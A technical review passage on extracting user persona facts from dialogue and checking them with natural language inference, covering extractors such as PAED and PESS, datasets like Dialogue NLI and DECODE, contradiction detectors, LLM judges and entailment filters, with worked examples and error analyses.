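PAED extracts only facts that are explicit in a sentence. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says they walk their own dogs every day and sometimes the neighbours' dogs. The explicit fact is (I, have_pet, dogs), but the sentence also suggests (I, like_animal, dogs). They left such implicit traits out of PersonaExt because they had no principled rule for labelling them.

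### Writing a whole profile at once

Many dialogue systems use profile sentences instead of triples. *Persona Extraction through Semantic Similarity for Emotional Support Conversation Generation* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents PESS, a model trained to read everything one speaker has said and write that speaker's profile as a set of sentences. PESS can therefore combine clues from several utterances, whereas PAED and GenRe work on one sentence at a time.

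PESS builds on BART, a model that turns one text into another. The earlier system PAL used a BART extractor trained to reproduce the profiles in Persona-Chat word by word. Han and colleagues found that this extractor left out some facts and made up others, so they added two training penalties to correct both errors.

Both penalties depend on comparing the generated profile with the real one. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector, and the program calculates the cosine similarity between every real sentence and every generated one. If the best match for a real sentence scores at least 0.9, the generated sentence counts as consistent. Otherwise the real sentence counts as missing.

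The completeness penalty trains the model to produce a new target that combines the consistent sentences it generated with the ones it missed. The model already gives its consistent sentences a high probability, so most of the penalty comes from the missing ones. The consistency penalty pulls the model's internal representations of consistent sentences towards that of the real profile and pushes those of the other sentences away.

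Given the utterance "I love hearing the rap hip hop music", PESS generated "My favorite music genre is hip hop", while PAL's extractor omitted the music preference and added "Black hair is my favorite color", which nothing in the conversation supported. Over the whole test set, PESS improved modestly on PAL's extractor, raising ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, from 43.0 to 44.3. Most of that gain came from the consistency penalty. Removing it lowered the score to 43.5, while removing the completeness penalty lowered it only to 44.1.

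These scores measure how closely the output resembles the profile a crowdworker was given, not whether the conversation supports it. In Han and colleagues' example, the speaker calls sushi "one of the foods I like", but PESS gets full credit for writing "favorite" because the real profile has "My favorite food is sushi". The completeness penalty also pushes the model to produce any part of the profile that the crowdworker never mentioned, which amounts to training it to guess.

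Sentence similarity is also a poor substitute for entailment. "I have two dogs" and "I have three dogs" are very similar, but they cannot both be true if each gives the speaker's exact number of dogs.

### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can extract profile statements by following written instructions, without training on triples. *RALI@iKAT 2026* (Hui, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a search assistant that does this, built for an evaluation in which each system talks to the same simulated user over several sessions. After every turn, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini looks for new facts about the user, and the system adds them to a list of sentences such as "I am vegetarian".

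In their published prompt, they instruct the model to extract durable facts that the user stated or clearly implied, write them in the first person, and exclude the assistant's inferences. Applying these rules by hand to the greyhound remark sorts the possible statements as follows.

| Possible statement | Basis in the remark | Result under the prompt's rules |
|---|---|---|
| I have two greyhounds | "my two greyhounds" | Keep |
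| I have two dogs | A greyhound is a dog | Keep, though it adds nothing to the statement about greyhounds |
| I work at a hospital | "my shift at the hospital" | Keep, as clearly implied |
| I walk my dogs before work | Nearly the speaker's own words | Keep, as a regular habit |
| I like dogs | Most people who walk their own dogs like them | Unclear |
| I am a nurse | Many hospital workers are nurses | Leave out |

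This profile keeps the number of dogs, which GenRe drops, and the order of the walk and the shift. The rules don't define "clearly implied" exactly, so two models, or two runs of the same model, could differ on whether to record that the speaker likes dogs.

Other prompts would give different results for the same remark. *HyPE* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini extract one set of details per utterance: a central item, what the speaker says about it, the speaker's feeling towards it, and one of five categories, such as "Routine or Habit" or "Relationship". The model might therefore record the greyhounds as part of a routine and omit the hospital job, or mention the job only as a detail of the walk.

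In *Point of Order* (2025), GPT-5 extracts the goals, beliefs and tone of speakers in civic meetings. It is prompted to include only information that is "explicitly stated or strongly implied", and to give a confidence level and supporting passages. A second prompt then combines the results for each speaker into a short description.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs stay fairly close to the conversation when their instructions are this strict. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o wrote profiles of the speakers in 298 dialogues. Two of the researchers rated 50 of the profiles for how well the dialogue supported them, and the average exceeded 4 out of 5 even on the more subjective parts. But the raters were on the team that wrote the prompt, and their ratings did not account for missing facts.

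A single extraction pass still leaves errors. In *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a checking step flagged 8% of GPT-4o-mini's extracted items as unsupported. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports that a benchmark of traits that show only across many scattered remarks is also highly challenging for current models.

### Typical errors

An extractor can miss facts or record false ones. Zhu and colleagues consider false ones worse, because speakers more readily tolerate an agent that overlooks something than one that is confused. Four kinds of false entry recur across these systems.

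An extractor may output a trait when the utterance reveals none. In *Using Natural Language Inference to Improve Persona Extraction from Dialogue*, DeLucia, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied their extractor to fantasy dialogue, and it produced a trait whatever the characters said. They traced the fault to training data in which every utterance came with a trait, and they added an entailment filter to address it.

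Such data leads to this error because training only ever raises the probability of some triple. The model never sees an example whose correct output is "none", so it has no reason to give that output any probability, even for a greeting. GenRe's training data has the same gap, since the researchers removed every example whose triple contained "None". Restricting the output then makes the error unavoidable. If the model may choose only among the permitted relations, the probability of relation *r* for utterance *u* is

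*p*(*r* | *u*) = exp(*z*ᵣ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

where *z*ᵣ is the model's score for *r* and the sum covers all permitted relations. The probabilities add up to 1 however low the scores are. "Hello, how are you doing tonight?" therefore still gets a relation, namely whichever fits least badly. The re-ranking step cannot help, because it picks the best of ten triples and has no option to reject them all. In Wu and colleagues' extractor, by contrast, every relation can score low at once, and their training data includes utterances with no triple.

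Adding trait-free utterances to the training data fixes this only if their labels are right. A program that labels utterances automatically gives the same label to those that reveal no trait and those it fails to match with the profile. A model trained on such examples learns to overlook real traits.

A prompt can create a similar problem. *ElasticMem* (2026) reprints a prompt for LangMem, a memory system. The prompt requests all personal facts about the user, permits only lines beginning with "FACT", and gives the model no explicit way to report that there are none. The *HyPE* prompt tells the model that the utterance contains persona information, so a system using it needs an earlier step to screen out greetings.

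An extractor may also attribute a fact to the wrong person. "My mother used to be a nurse" should not produce a statement that the speaker was a nurse, and *HyPE* includes this sentence in its prompt as a worked example, with "mother" as the central item. The standard data contains few such cases. In the dataset behind GenRe, the subject is "I" in 93% of triples, so an extractor that always answered "I" would nearly always get the subject right. High scores on this data are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell people apart.

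The problem grows when the input contains several speakers. Zhu and colleagues found that their model had difficulty matching facts to the right speaker across a dialogue, because both people say "I" and use pronouns for others. PESS avoids this confusion by reading only one speaker's utterances, but it then misses the questions needed to understand short answers. In one conversation from Han and colleagues' test data, a speaker whose girlfriend has left answers "Four years". Without the other speaker's question about how long the couple were together, it is unclear what the four years refers to.

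An LLM can read both sides of a conversation if its instructions separate context from evidence. The prompt in *CounterPersona* (2026), a study of how to stop people from copying someone's personality out of chat logs, lets the model use the other speaker's turns to interpret the conversation, but only the target's own turns as evidence about the target. This matters when the other speaker is an assistant, because assistants often state guesses about the user. If the assistant says "You must be a wonderful nurse" and the user carries on without addressing it, the user has not claimed to be a nurse.

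An extractor may record a passing state as a lasting trait. Wu and colleagues' extractor read "I am well and you? It is cold" and recorded that the speaker likes cold weather. A similar error could occur if the greyhound speaker said "I'm walking two greyhounds this week while my sister is away". An extractor that recorded "I have two greyhounds" would treat a temporary arrangement as permanent and someone else's dogs as the speaker's. The original remark is safer to extract from because "I walk" usually describes a habit, whereas "I'm walking" usually describes something current or temporary.

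Hui and colleagues' prompt guards against this error by asking for durable facts. *HERO* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that separates one-time facts, passing states and stable traits, so a system can remember that a user was exhausted on Tuesday without describing them as a tired person. But a single remark does not always show which category applies. Someone who says "I work nights" may have done so for ten years or may be covering for a colleague.

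Finally, the extractor may record a guess as a fact. Wu and colleagues' system concluded from "Tired from too many parties" that the speaker likes partying. As they point out, attending many parties does not mean enjoying them. Their training data encourages such guesses. In Welleck and colleagues' dataset, for example, "I just got back from the club" counts as entailing "I like to dance at the club", although the speaker may have gone there to work.

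Some prompts explicitly call for guesses. The prompt that *ElasticMem* reprints for another memory system, MemoryBank, instructs the model to summarise the user's personality and plan responses "based on your speculation". Such guesses may help an assistant choose a tone, but the resulting profile does not separate what the user said from what the model guessed.

*Point of Order* asks for supporting passages, which makes guesses easier to trace, but the model can still quote a real passage that does not justify its conclusion. For example, it could cite "my shift at the hospital" to support "I am a nurse". A system therefore also has to check whether the passage entails the statement.

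## Training a model to recognise support and contradiction

An NLI model can check whether "my shift at the hospital" entails "I am a nurse", but it first has to learn the three labels from examples. Welleck and colleagues built Dialogue NLI, a set of conversational examples, by using a program to label pairs of Persona-Chat sentences based on their triples. This made a large dataset possible, but it put the program's mistakes into the training data.

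### Labels computed from triples

Annotators chose a triple for each of 10,832 profile statements. A program then assigned these triples to utterances. For each profile statement, it searched everything said by speakers who had that statement in their profile, and gave an utterance the statement's triple if the utterance contained the triple's object or was worded similarly enough to the statement. For example, "No, but my dog sometimes does" could receive (i, have_pet, dog).

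A pair of sentences with the same triple counts as entailment. For example, a remark about "my chess tournaments" and the statement "i like to play chess" both have the triple (i, like_activity, chess), so the first counts as entailing the second.

To make contradictions, the program changes one part of a triple. If it changes the relation, (i, like_activity, cooking) becomes (i, dislike, cooking), so "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" contradicts "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden". If it changes the object, "short" becomes "tall", so "height is missing from my stature" contradicts "i am 7 foot tall". For numbers, the program rewrites the sentence itself, so "i have a brother and 3 sisters" contradicts the same sentence with four sisters.

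Neutral pairs also come from three rules. The program pairs an utterance that has no triple, such as "how are you today?", with any profile statement. It pairs statements about different facts from the same profile, since people who write a profile rarely repeat or contradict themselves. It also pairs sentences whose relations the researchers assumed to be independent, such as owning a car and having pets.

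The training set has 310,110 pairs, about a third for each label. Changed objects account for 71% of the contradictions, changed relations for 20% and changed numbers for 9%.

The rules don't capture the conflict between "I have two dogs" and "I have no pets", so a model trained on Dialogue NLI has to generalise from other pairs to learn that a dog owner has a pet. The rules do cover the reverse case, from having a pet to having a dog, which is neutral because a pet owner may not have a dog.

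### What the accuracy figures measure

Welleck and colleagues had three people label each of the 16,500 test pairs. They made a human-checked test set from the pairs where at least two of these labels matched the program's label. This left 12,376 pairs, or 75%, though the share differs a good deal between rules.

| How the program made the pair | Label | Test pairs | Share that people upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
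| Same triple | Entailment | 5,400 | 80% |
| Utterance without a triple | Neutral | 3,000 | 76% |
| Different facts from one profile | Neutral | 2,000 | 73% |
| Independent relations | Neutral | 400 | 65% |
| Changed relation | Contradiction | 472 | 68% |
| Changed object | Contradiction | 4,228 | 67% |
| Changed number | Contradiction | 1,000 | 88% |

The best model was ESIM, a network that compares two sentences word by word. It scored 88.2% on the full test set and 92.45% on the human-checked set. The first figure means that ESIM matched the program's labels more often than people did. Together, the two figures imply that ESIM also gave the program's label to about three quarters of the 4,124 pairs that people had rejected, so it had learned some labelling patterns that people consider wrong.

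This may explain why later models have improved so little on the full test set. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses a BERT model trained on Dialogue NLI to score how well utterances fit a profile. The BERT model is newer and larger than ESIM, but it reached 88.9% on the test set, less than a point above ESIM.

A second network, InferSent, scored 89.96% on the human-checked set when trained on Dialogue NLI, but 47.03% when trained on the photo captions of Bowman and colleagues. The lower score is better than always choosing the most common label (34.96%), but worse than a version trained on Dialogue NLI that saw only the second sentence of each pair (51.52%). Welleck and colleagues attribute the caption-trained model's lower score to the difference between captions and conversation. The labelling conventions also differ, because two captions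 describe one photo, so unrelated scenes usually conflict, whereas most unrelated remarks about a person can both be true.

ESIM improved to 99.69% when given the correct triples. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) reports a similar effect in task dialogues, such as restaurant bookings. It describes a program that checks a dialogue against a set of constraints. The program was right 91.6% of the time when humans annotated the facts in the dialogue, and 75.9% of the time when GPT-4o extracted them. Extraction errors caused most of the drop.

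### When both facts can be true

The rule that changes the object covers nationality, schools attended, the job someone wants and the kind of place they work, as well as professions. But people can have two nationalities or two part-time jobs. If the greyhound speaker also says "I teach at a college on Fridays", the rule labels this as contradicting "I work at a hospital". It would also label "I live in Austin" and "I live in Texas" as contradictory, although the first entails the second.

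Some pairs may also have been rejected because the program gave an utterance the wrong triple. That can't explain rejections of pairs made up of two profile statements, because people had chosen both triples. Annotators still rejected 29% of those pairs when the program had changed the object, but only 12% of pairs with a changed number. People seem to take "I have 3 sisters" as an exact count, which leaves little room for another interpretation.

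A classifier trained on these labels is likely to label a user's mention of a second job as a contradiction, and a memory system that relied on the classifier could delete a true statement.

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), a language model receives a pair of sentences labelled as contradictory and has to write an explanation under which both hold. For "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor", the explanation could be that the speaker retrained as a doctor after ten years of practising law. If a plausible explanation is easy to find, an assistant could ask the user about it before changing the profile.

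### Contradictions written by people

Dialogue NLI covers only personal facts, and its sentence pairs lack the surrounding conversation. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) collected contradictions inside dialogues in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. They showed crowdworkers the start of an existing conversation and asked them to continue it so that the last utterance contradicted something the same speaker had said. The workers also marked which earlier utterances it contradicted.

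The DECODE dataset contains 17,713 contradictory dialogues and an equal number of ordinary ones. Three more people checked some of the contradictory dialogues, and the 4,121 on which all three agreed went into the validation and test sets. Models trained on DECODE are limited to two labels, contradiction and no contradiction, so they can't identify support for a profile statement.

Nie and colleagues compared two ways to check the last utterance *u*ₙ. In the first, a model reads the whole dialogue as one text, with markers to show who is speaking. In the second, it compares *u*ₙ separately with each earlier utterance *u*ᵢ by the same speaker and takes the highest probability of contradiction:

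*p* = max *f*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ)

If the speaker who mentioned a greyhound now says "I have no pets", the second method compares this with each of that speaker's earlier turns. The pair containing the greyhound remark should score highest, which also shows where the contradiction lies. However, the model isn't given the other speaker's words, so if someone answers "No, never" to a question about pets, the pair doesn't show what they are denying. The method also misses contradictions that depend on three or more statements.

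RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 96.85% on contradictions that people had written when it read the whole dialogue, and 93.19% when it read pairs of utterances. Pairs worked better on 764 dialogues between people and chatbots, half of which ended in a contradiction by the chatbot. In one, the chatbot called itself a stay-at-home mom and then said it had no kids yet. RoBERTa scored 84.69% on these dialogues when it read pairs and 70.03% when it read whole dialogues.

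In another test, Nie and colleagues took the contradictory dialogues and deleted the earlier turns that the last utterance contradicted, so that the right answer became "no contradiction". The model that read whole dialogues gave that answer in only 34.4% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the model that read pairs. The whole-dialogue model had apparently learned to flag lines that look like a crowdworker trying to contradict something, even when nothing was left to contradict.

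DECODE also changes the interpretation of the domain gap in Dialogue NLI. In the three cases below, RoBERTa compared pairs, and only its training data differed.

| Training data | Contradictions written by people | Chatbot dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and other general text | 77.40% | 73.17% |
| Dialogue NLI | 76.54% | 75.26% |
| DECODE | 93.19% | 84.69% |

Training on Dialogue NLI gave almost no advantage over training on general text, even though Dialogue NLI's sentences come from conversations. The model was stronger than InferSent and had only two labels to choose from, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 47.03%. Still, they suggest that much of the earlier gap came from the conventions of Dialogue NLI rather than from conversation itself.

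Half the examples in each of these test sets are contradictions, but contradictions are much rarer in real chat. Nie and colleagues ran their best detector on the full chatbot conversations, where only 381 of 8,933 utterances were contradictions. The detector found 74% of them, but only 24% of the utterances it flagged were contradictory. Roughly 280 of its flags were correct and 900 were false, so a system that deleted every flagged utterance would mostly delete ones that contradicted nothing.

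The detector's scores are more useful as averages. Across the chatbots, its average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. A false alarm also does less harm when the system re-ranks replies, because it has other candidates to choose from.

### Contradictions written by models

In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots' contradictions are often unclear, unlike those people write on request. They collected 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 consistent ones from eight models, including ChatGPT and several versions of BlenderBot.

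They looked for follow-up questions, such as "Do you do ballet practice often?" after a speaker has mentioned hurting a toe at ballet. To find these automatically, they divided the probability of a question given the earlier remark by its probability without it. A high ratio means that the question depends on the remark. Each model then answered as the first speaker, and some replied that they had never done ballet.

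Three people judged each reply. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them said it was, and as consistent only if all three judged it consistent. When at least one person saw a contradiction in a model-written reply, the other two agreed in 30.4% of cases, compared with 78.4% for contradictions from DECODE. One chatbot said an interview had gone well because the company had called back "to set up an interview", which is a contradiction only if both mentions refer to the same interview.

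Some chatbots contradicted themselves within a single reply. One said it had visited a destination before but had never been to that country. For seven of the eight models (all but ChatGPT), at least 8% of a sample of contradictory replies had this fault, while none of 200 human-written contradictions did. ChatGPT produced only 113 of the 10,503 contradictions, so most of the collection comes from weaker models.

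Sato and colleagues trained one contradiction detector on DECODE and another on the same number of their own examples, then tested each on replies from a model whose output was not in the training data. The DECODE detector scored 95.2% on human-written contradictions but only 54 to 66% on the model-written ones, where guessing would give 50%. The detector trained on their own examples scored 69 to 80% on the model-written ones, and one trained on Dialogue NLI scored 54 to 60%.

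The method of collection probably exaggerates this difference. Each model wrote 100 candidate replies per question, and the researchers used a detector from Nie and colleagues to pick likely contradictions. The consistent replies in the collection are therefore ones that such a detector tends to flag by mistake. On Nie and colleagues' chatbot dialogues, which were not filtered this way, a detector trained on all of DECODE scored 82.9%, and the one trained on model-written replies scored 78.7% with about half as much training data. When the DECODE training data was cut to the same size, its detector scored 74.9%.

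### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training pairs, only the dialogue and a prompt asking whether the last turn contradicts an earlier one. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this method for their persona study because they thought trained classifiers might miss subtle contradictions. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested five LLM judges on 500 of Sato and colleagues' dialogues, half of them contradictory.

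They also tested VISTA, the longer procedure their paper is named after. It splits each turn into separate claims and compares them with a growing list of claims from earlier turns. In one version the LLM was given only the claims, and in another it was also given the dialogue.

| LLM | Single prompt | Claims only | Claims and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.4% | 54.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
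| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.8% | 65.6% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 50.2% | 58.2% |

Sato and colleagues' own detector scored 69 to 80%. GPT-5 did clearly better, while the other judges did about as well or worse, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ. The choice of judge evidently matters more than the choice between a judge and a classifier. With a single prompt, Llama labelled nearly everything a contradiction, so it caught 94% of the real contradictions, but only 52% of the cases it flagged were correct.

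Dialogue context helped the LLMs but had misled RoBERTa. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says its brother lives out of town and later says its brother lives in the city. The two claims are compatible on their own, because the assistant could have two brothers, but in the conversation both are plainly about the same one. GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions when given only the claims and 86% when also given the dialogue. RoBERTa had trouble with whole dialogues because of patterns in its training data, and a prompted LLM has not been trained on those patterns.

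LLM judges are not much steadier than trained classifiers when a dialogue's wording changes. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made small changes to DECODE dialogues and counted how often a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Averaged over 17 kinds of change, this happened in 7.8 to 8.8% of cases for three trained classifiers and 5.1 to 8.4% for five LLMs. Each kind of change had only about 100 examples, so most of these differences are within the margin of error.

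Negation made 25 to 39% of each model's answers switch between right and wrong. This is a serious weakness for profiles, where "I have pets" and "I don't have pets" differ by one word. Casual wording switched 10 to 12% of the classifiers' answers, compared with 2 to 6% of the LLMs' answers. Names and customs from less familiar regions tended to affect the LLMs more. The measure covers only stability, so a model that is always wrong would get a perfect score.

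A small model trained for a narrow task can still outperform a much larger one. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) studies users who make a request that conflicts with an earlier one without saying that they have changed their mind. For example, a user plans a family trip with children and then asks for a late-night jazz show. In a first test, 16 LLMs identified an average of 25% of such conflicts, and the best found 53%. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 2,487 generated examples, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on their full benchmark. These conflicts concern what users want, but contradictions in what users say about themselves present a similar problem, as when a user mentions "my dogs" after saying they had no pets.

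The trained classifier usually needs less computation. It is a small network that makes one quick comparison for each earlier utterance, so a developer can run it on every reply. VISTA needs several LLM calls per turn and takes between 10 seconds and 3 minutes to check one dialogue, depending on the model, which is acceptable for testing but too slow for live chat. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) recommends a ready-made classifier, DeBERTa, as a cost-effective way to grade answers to questions. It had been trained on 885,242 pairs from 33 datasets and needed no further training.

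Some researchers use both. *D-SMART* (2025) has GPT-4 grade the overall quality of a dialogue and uses DeBERTa to measure consistency. If *P*ₑ is the probability that the earlier dialogue entails a turn and *P*_c the probability that it contradicts it, the turn's score is

(*P*ₑ − *P*_c + 1) / 2

A turn that follows from the dialogue scores near 1, and a contradiction scores near 0. On its own, a score of about 0.5 can mean either that the turn adds a new, compatible fact or that the classifier gives entailment and contradiction similar probabilities.

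How well either method agrees with people depends on how well people agree with each other. Sato and colleagues' judges had a Fleiss' κ of only 0.41 to 0.47. *SAUCE* (2026) tests a DeBERTa classifier on statements about recorded conversations, and all annotators agreed on only half of them. Many of the labelled entailments were questionable or held only given the whole conversation.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on clear cases. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* chose an NLI judge from 13 LLMs by testing them on pairs that 100 people had labelled, keeping only those where at least 80 of them agreed. Gemma-4-31B-it performed best. The test gives little evidence of how a judge handles disputed pairs, such as the greyhound remark with "I like dogs".

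## Removing profile statements that the conversation does not support

An extractor may record "I am a nurse" when the speaker has mentioned only a hospital shift. After extraction, an entailment filter discards any profile statement unless an NLI model finds that the conversation entails it. In the simplest version, the premise is the utterance the statement came from, and the hypothesis is the statement.

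Given the greyhound remark, the filter should keep "I have two dogs" and drop both "I have no pets" and "I am a nurse". A filter that checked only for contradictions would keep "I am a nurse", because the remark doesn't contradict it.

### Filtering and re-ranking

Re-ranking also uses an NLI model, but it changes the order of the candidates and discards none of them. DeLucia and colleagues tried both methods on triples. Their extractor proposes several triples for an utterance, and the re-ranker gives each one the score

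ℓ + log *P*ₑ

where ℓ is the average log probability that the extractor gives to the words of the triple, and *P*ₑ is the NLI model's probability that the utterance entails it. The top-scoring triple becomes the output.

The rule adds log *P*ₑ to a triple's score only when the NLI model predicts entailment, and leaves other scores unchanged. It was meant to promote entailed triples without penalising others that the extractor scored highly. As published, however, it can only lower the scores of entailed triples, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Suppose "I am a nurse" starts at −0.35 and "I have two dogs" at −0.40, and only the second is predicted to be entailed, with a probability of 95%. The score for "I have two dogs" drops to −0.45, while the score for "I am a nurse" stays the same. If the rule applied to every candidate, and "I am a nurse" had a 5% probability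 of entailment, its score would fall to −3.35 and it would rank below "I have two dogs". The paper's illustration shows an unsupported triple moving down, so the code may differ from the description.

Even a corrected re-ranker would always return a triple, like the one in GenRe. The filter can return none.

### A test on fantasy characters

DeLucia and colleagues needed that option because they were moving an extractor to a new kind of conversation. They had fine-tuned BART on PersonaExt, the everyday chat that Zhu and colleagues relabelled for PAED, after reducing its 105 relations to four broad ones: characteristic, routine or habit, goal or plan, and experience. These can describe characters as different as a pirate and an accountant. On everyday chat, the main results table shows 66% accuracy on whole triples for the extractor and 61% for PAED. The paper's text and an appendix comparison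 of prompt formats both list 60% for the extractor, but 66% seems the better figure to use.

They then ran the extractor on LIGHT, a collection of role-played conversations between fantasy characters such as dragons, pirates and kings. It has 10,268 dialogues and 1,382 characters, each described in three or four sentences. The extractor found a trait in 87% of utterances.

The filter started as a DeBERTa classifier trained on general NLI data and was then tuned on pairs of utterances and persona facts. The tuning data excluded Dialogue NLI because it shares its source conversations with the test data. Nearly all pairs in PersonaExt are entailments, so a classifier tuned on it alone never predicted "no entailment" and scored 11% on ComFact, a second dataset that matches sentences with commonsense facts. Tuning on both datasets raised accuracy from 67% to 94% on their combined test set, which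 included no pairs from LIGHT.

With the tuned filter, the number of triples extracted from LIGHT fell from 41,709 to 4,030, and the share of utterances with a trait fell from 87% to 9%. Many utterances in a role-play reveal nothing about the speaker, so a large drop was desirable. Two of the researchers rated the output for ten randomly chosen characters to check whether the filter had removed the right triples.

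They did this for three ways of generating triples. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step and gives one triple per utterance. Beam search keeps the five most probable sequences at each step, and diverse beam search also favors sequences that differ from each other. The table shows how many of the rated triples they accepted.

| Decoding | No filter | Tuned NLI filter | General NLI filter |
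|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 338 of 532 (64%) | 49 of 72 (68%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Beam search | 331 of 524 (63%) | 82 of 157 (52%) | 38 of 68 (56%) |
| Diverse beam search | 335 of 537 (62%) | 68 of 117 (58%) | 32 of 53 (60%) |

DeLucia and colleagues call greedy decoding with the tuned filter the best system. It is the only one of the six filtered systems that beat its unfiltered version, but the gain is weak evidence that the filter helps. The filter removed 460 of the 532 triples, 171 of them bad and 289 acceptable, and left 49 acceptable triples among the remaining 72. Deleting 460 triples at random would leave about 46 acceptable ones on average, and would leave 49 or more roughly one time in four. With only 72 triples left, the 95% confidence interval for the share accepted runs from about 57% to 78%, which includes the original 64%.

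The 11-point drop with beam search is based on more triples and is harder to attribute to chance. An appendix, whose totals differ slightly, lists the raters' reasons for rejecting triples. Before filtering, 86 of the 205 rejected triples were too vague to be useful, compared with 51 of 75 after. The guidelines give (we, characteristic, like activity it) as an example of a vague triple. With beam search, the filter chooses from five candidates, and a vague triple may be the easiest one to entail. Greedy decoding produces only one candidate, so if that candidate fails, the filter has no vague triple to replace it with.

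The same appendix reports that, with greedy decoding, the number of triples that contradicted the character's description fell from 54 to 3, a steeper drop than for acceptable triples. Re-ranking barely changed quality, with 61 to 63% of triples accepted.

### Fit with the character or support in the utterance

The raters compared each triple with the character's description, while the filter compared it with the utterance, so a triple can pass one comparison and fail the other. The raters accepted any trait that was reasonable for the character. If a description didn't mention family, they accepted both "has sibling sister" and "has no siblings". They also accepted a liking for venison for one dragon, for example, although its description doesn't mention it.

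By the same standard, "I am a nurse" would be acceptable for a character described as a hospital worker. If the speaker had mentioned only a shift, a filter would be right to remove the statement, but the removal would be counted as losing a good triple. Some of the 289 acceptable triples were probably such guesses, though we can't tell from the ratings how many. The standard can also reject a trait that the conversation supports, as when a character described as a pirate lies about being a merchant.

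So the experiment provides little evidence about how well the filter removes triples that the utterance does not support. Measuring that would require raters to read each utterance and judge whether it supports the triple. The standard that the experiment's raters used may be more useful for fictional characters, but not for real users.

### One utterance or the whole history

A true statement can also fail because its evidence is spread over several turns. A user might say "I have two greyhounds" on Monday and "They're both rescues" on Thursday. Neither utterance entails "I have two rescue greyhounds", but together they do.

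Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 assistant memory entries that language models had written about two sets of long conversations against the passages each model cited as evidence. The cited passages failed to support 42.5% of the entries in one set and 51.0% in the other. About 60% of these unsupported entries did have support when Liu and Zhao included as many as 12 related passages from earlier in the conversation. A filter that checks only the cited passages would tend to reject those entries.

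Three language models were then used to decide which of 391 profile entries to admit. The entries had settled labels, with 313 marked as supported by the conversation and 78 as unsupported. Most of the labels came from other language models, but people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels in it.

| Model | Evidence | Supported entries kept | Unsupported entries admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
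| Qwen | Cited passages | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 90% | 81% |
| Gemma | Cited passages | 84% | 67% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 97% | 77% |
| Llama | Cited passages | 95% | 83% |
| Llama | Wider history | 97% | 90% |

With the wider history, Gemma and Llama kept more true entries but also admitted more false ones. One false entry combined two facts from the conversation, that a woman hoped to found a sports academy and that she had supportive friends, into the unsupported claim that she was "actively building" the academy with their support.

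A controlled test with Qwen suggests that related facts in the evidence, rather than its length alone, lead the model to accept false combinations of facts. Qwen accepted 65 to 88% of these combinations when the evidence contained facts that made them plausible, but only 0 to 10% when Liu and Zhao replaced those facts with irrelevant text of the same length. A profile could therefore be more likely to list a user as a nurse if they mention a hospital shift in March and a biology degree in May than if they mention only the shift.

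### Repairing entries instead of deleting them

Many bad profile entries are partly right. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, built profiles of ten people from their real conversations with an AI companion over up to 120 days. Their pipeline proposed 7,176 claims and dropped 2,654 (37%). Of the dropped claims, 1,508 cited no evidence, 693 had no basis in the evidence they cited, and 453 were unreliable given that evidence. The errors included hopes that the extractor had recorded as facts.

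Merging duplicates and recovering some missed material left 3,580 claims, and a later audit reached a verdict on 3,378 of them. It found that 44% were supported as written, 30% were repairable, and 13% were unsupported despite passing the earlier filtering. Most of the rest needed further review. Deleting every claim that wasn't fully supported would have discarded the repairable 30%.

Yang and colleagues use a cascade meant to keep the supported part of an entry. For example, the greyhound remark might produce the entry "I am a nurse and I have two dogs".

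1. The system finds the turn most similar to the entry, here the greyhound remark, and an NLI model compares the two. If the turn entails the entry, the system keeps it unchanged. This entry comes out as neutral because of the nursing job.
2. A language model splits the failed entry into single facts, "I am a nurse" and "I have two dogs".
3. The NLI model compares each fact with the same turn. "I have two dogs" passes.
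4. A language model reads the turn and either revises or discards each fact that failed. It may revise small errors, such as a wrong date, and should discard pure inventions. It could therefore change "I am a nurse" to "I work at a hospital" or drop it.
5. The system puts the surviving facts back together.

A plain filter would have removed the mention of the dogs along with the nursing job. The cascade also saves compute by using the language model only for entries that fail the NLI check. The check flagged 16% of the entries written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, about twice the share for GPT-4o-mini.

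Yang and colleagues measured the cascade's contribution by removing it from their full system, on a benchmark of long conversations between users and assistants.

| Measure | With the cascade | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored entries that are correct | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Known facts that the memory captures | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Answers with invented content | 17.4% | 21.4% |
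| Answers that omit needed content | 19.1% | 18.3% |

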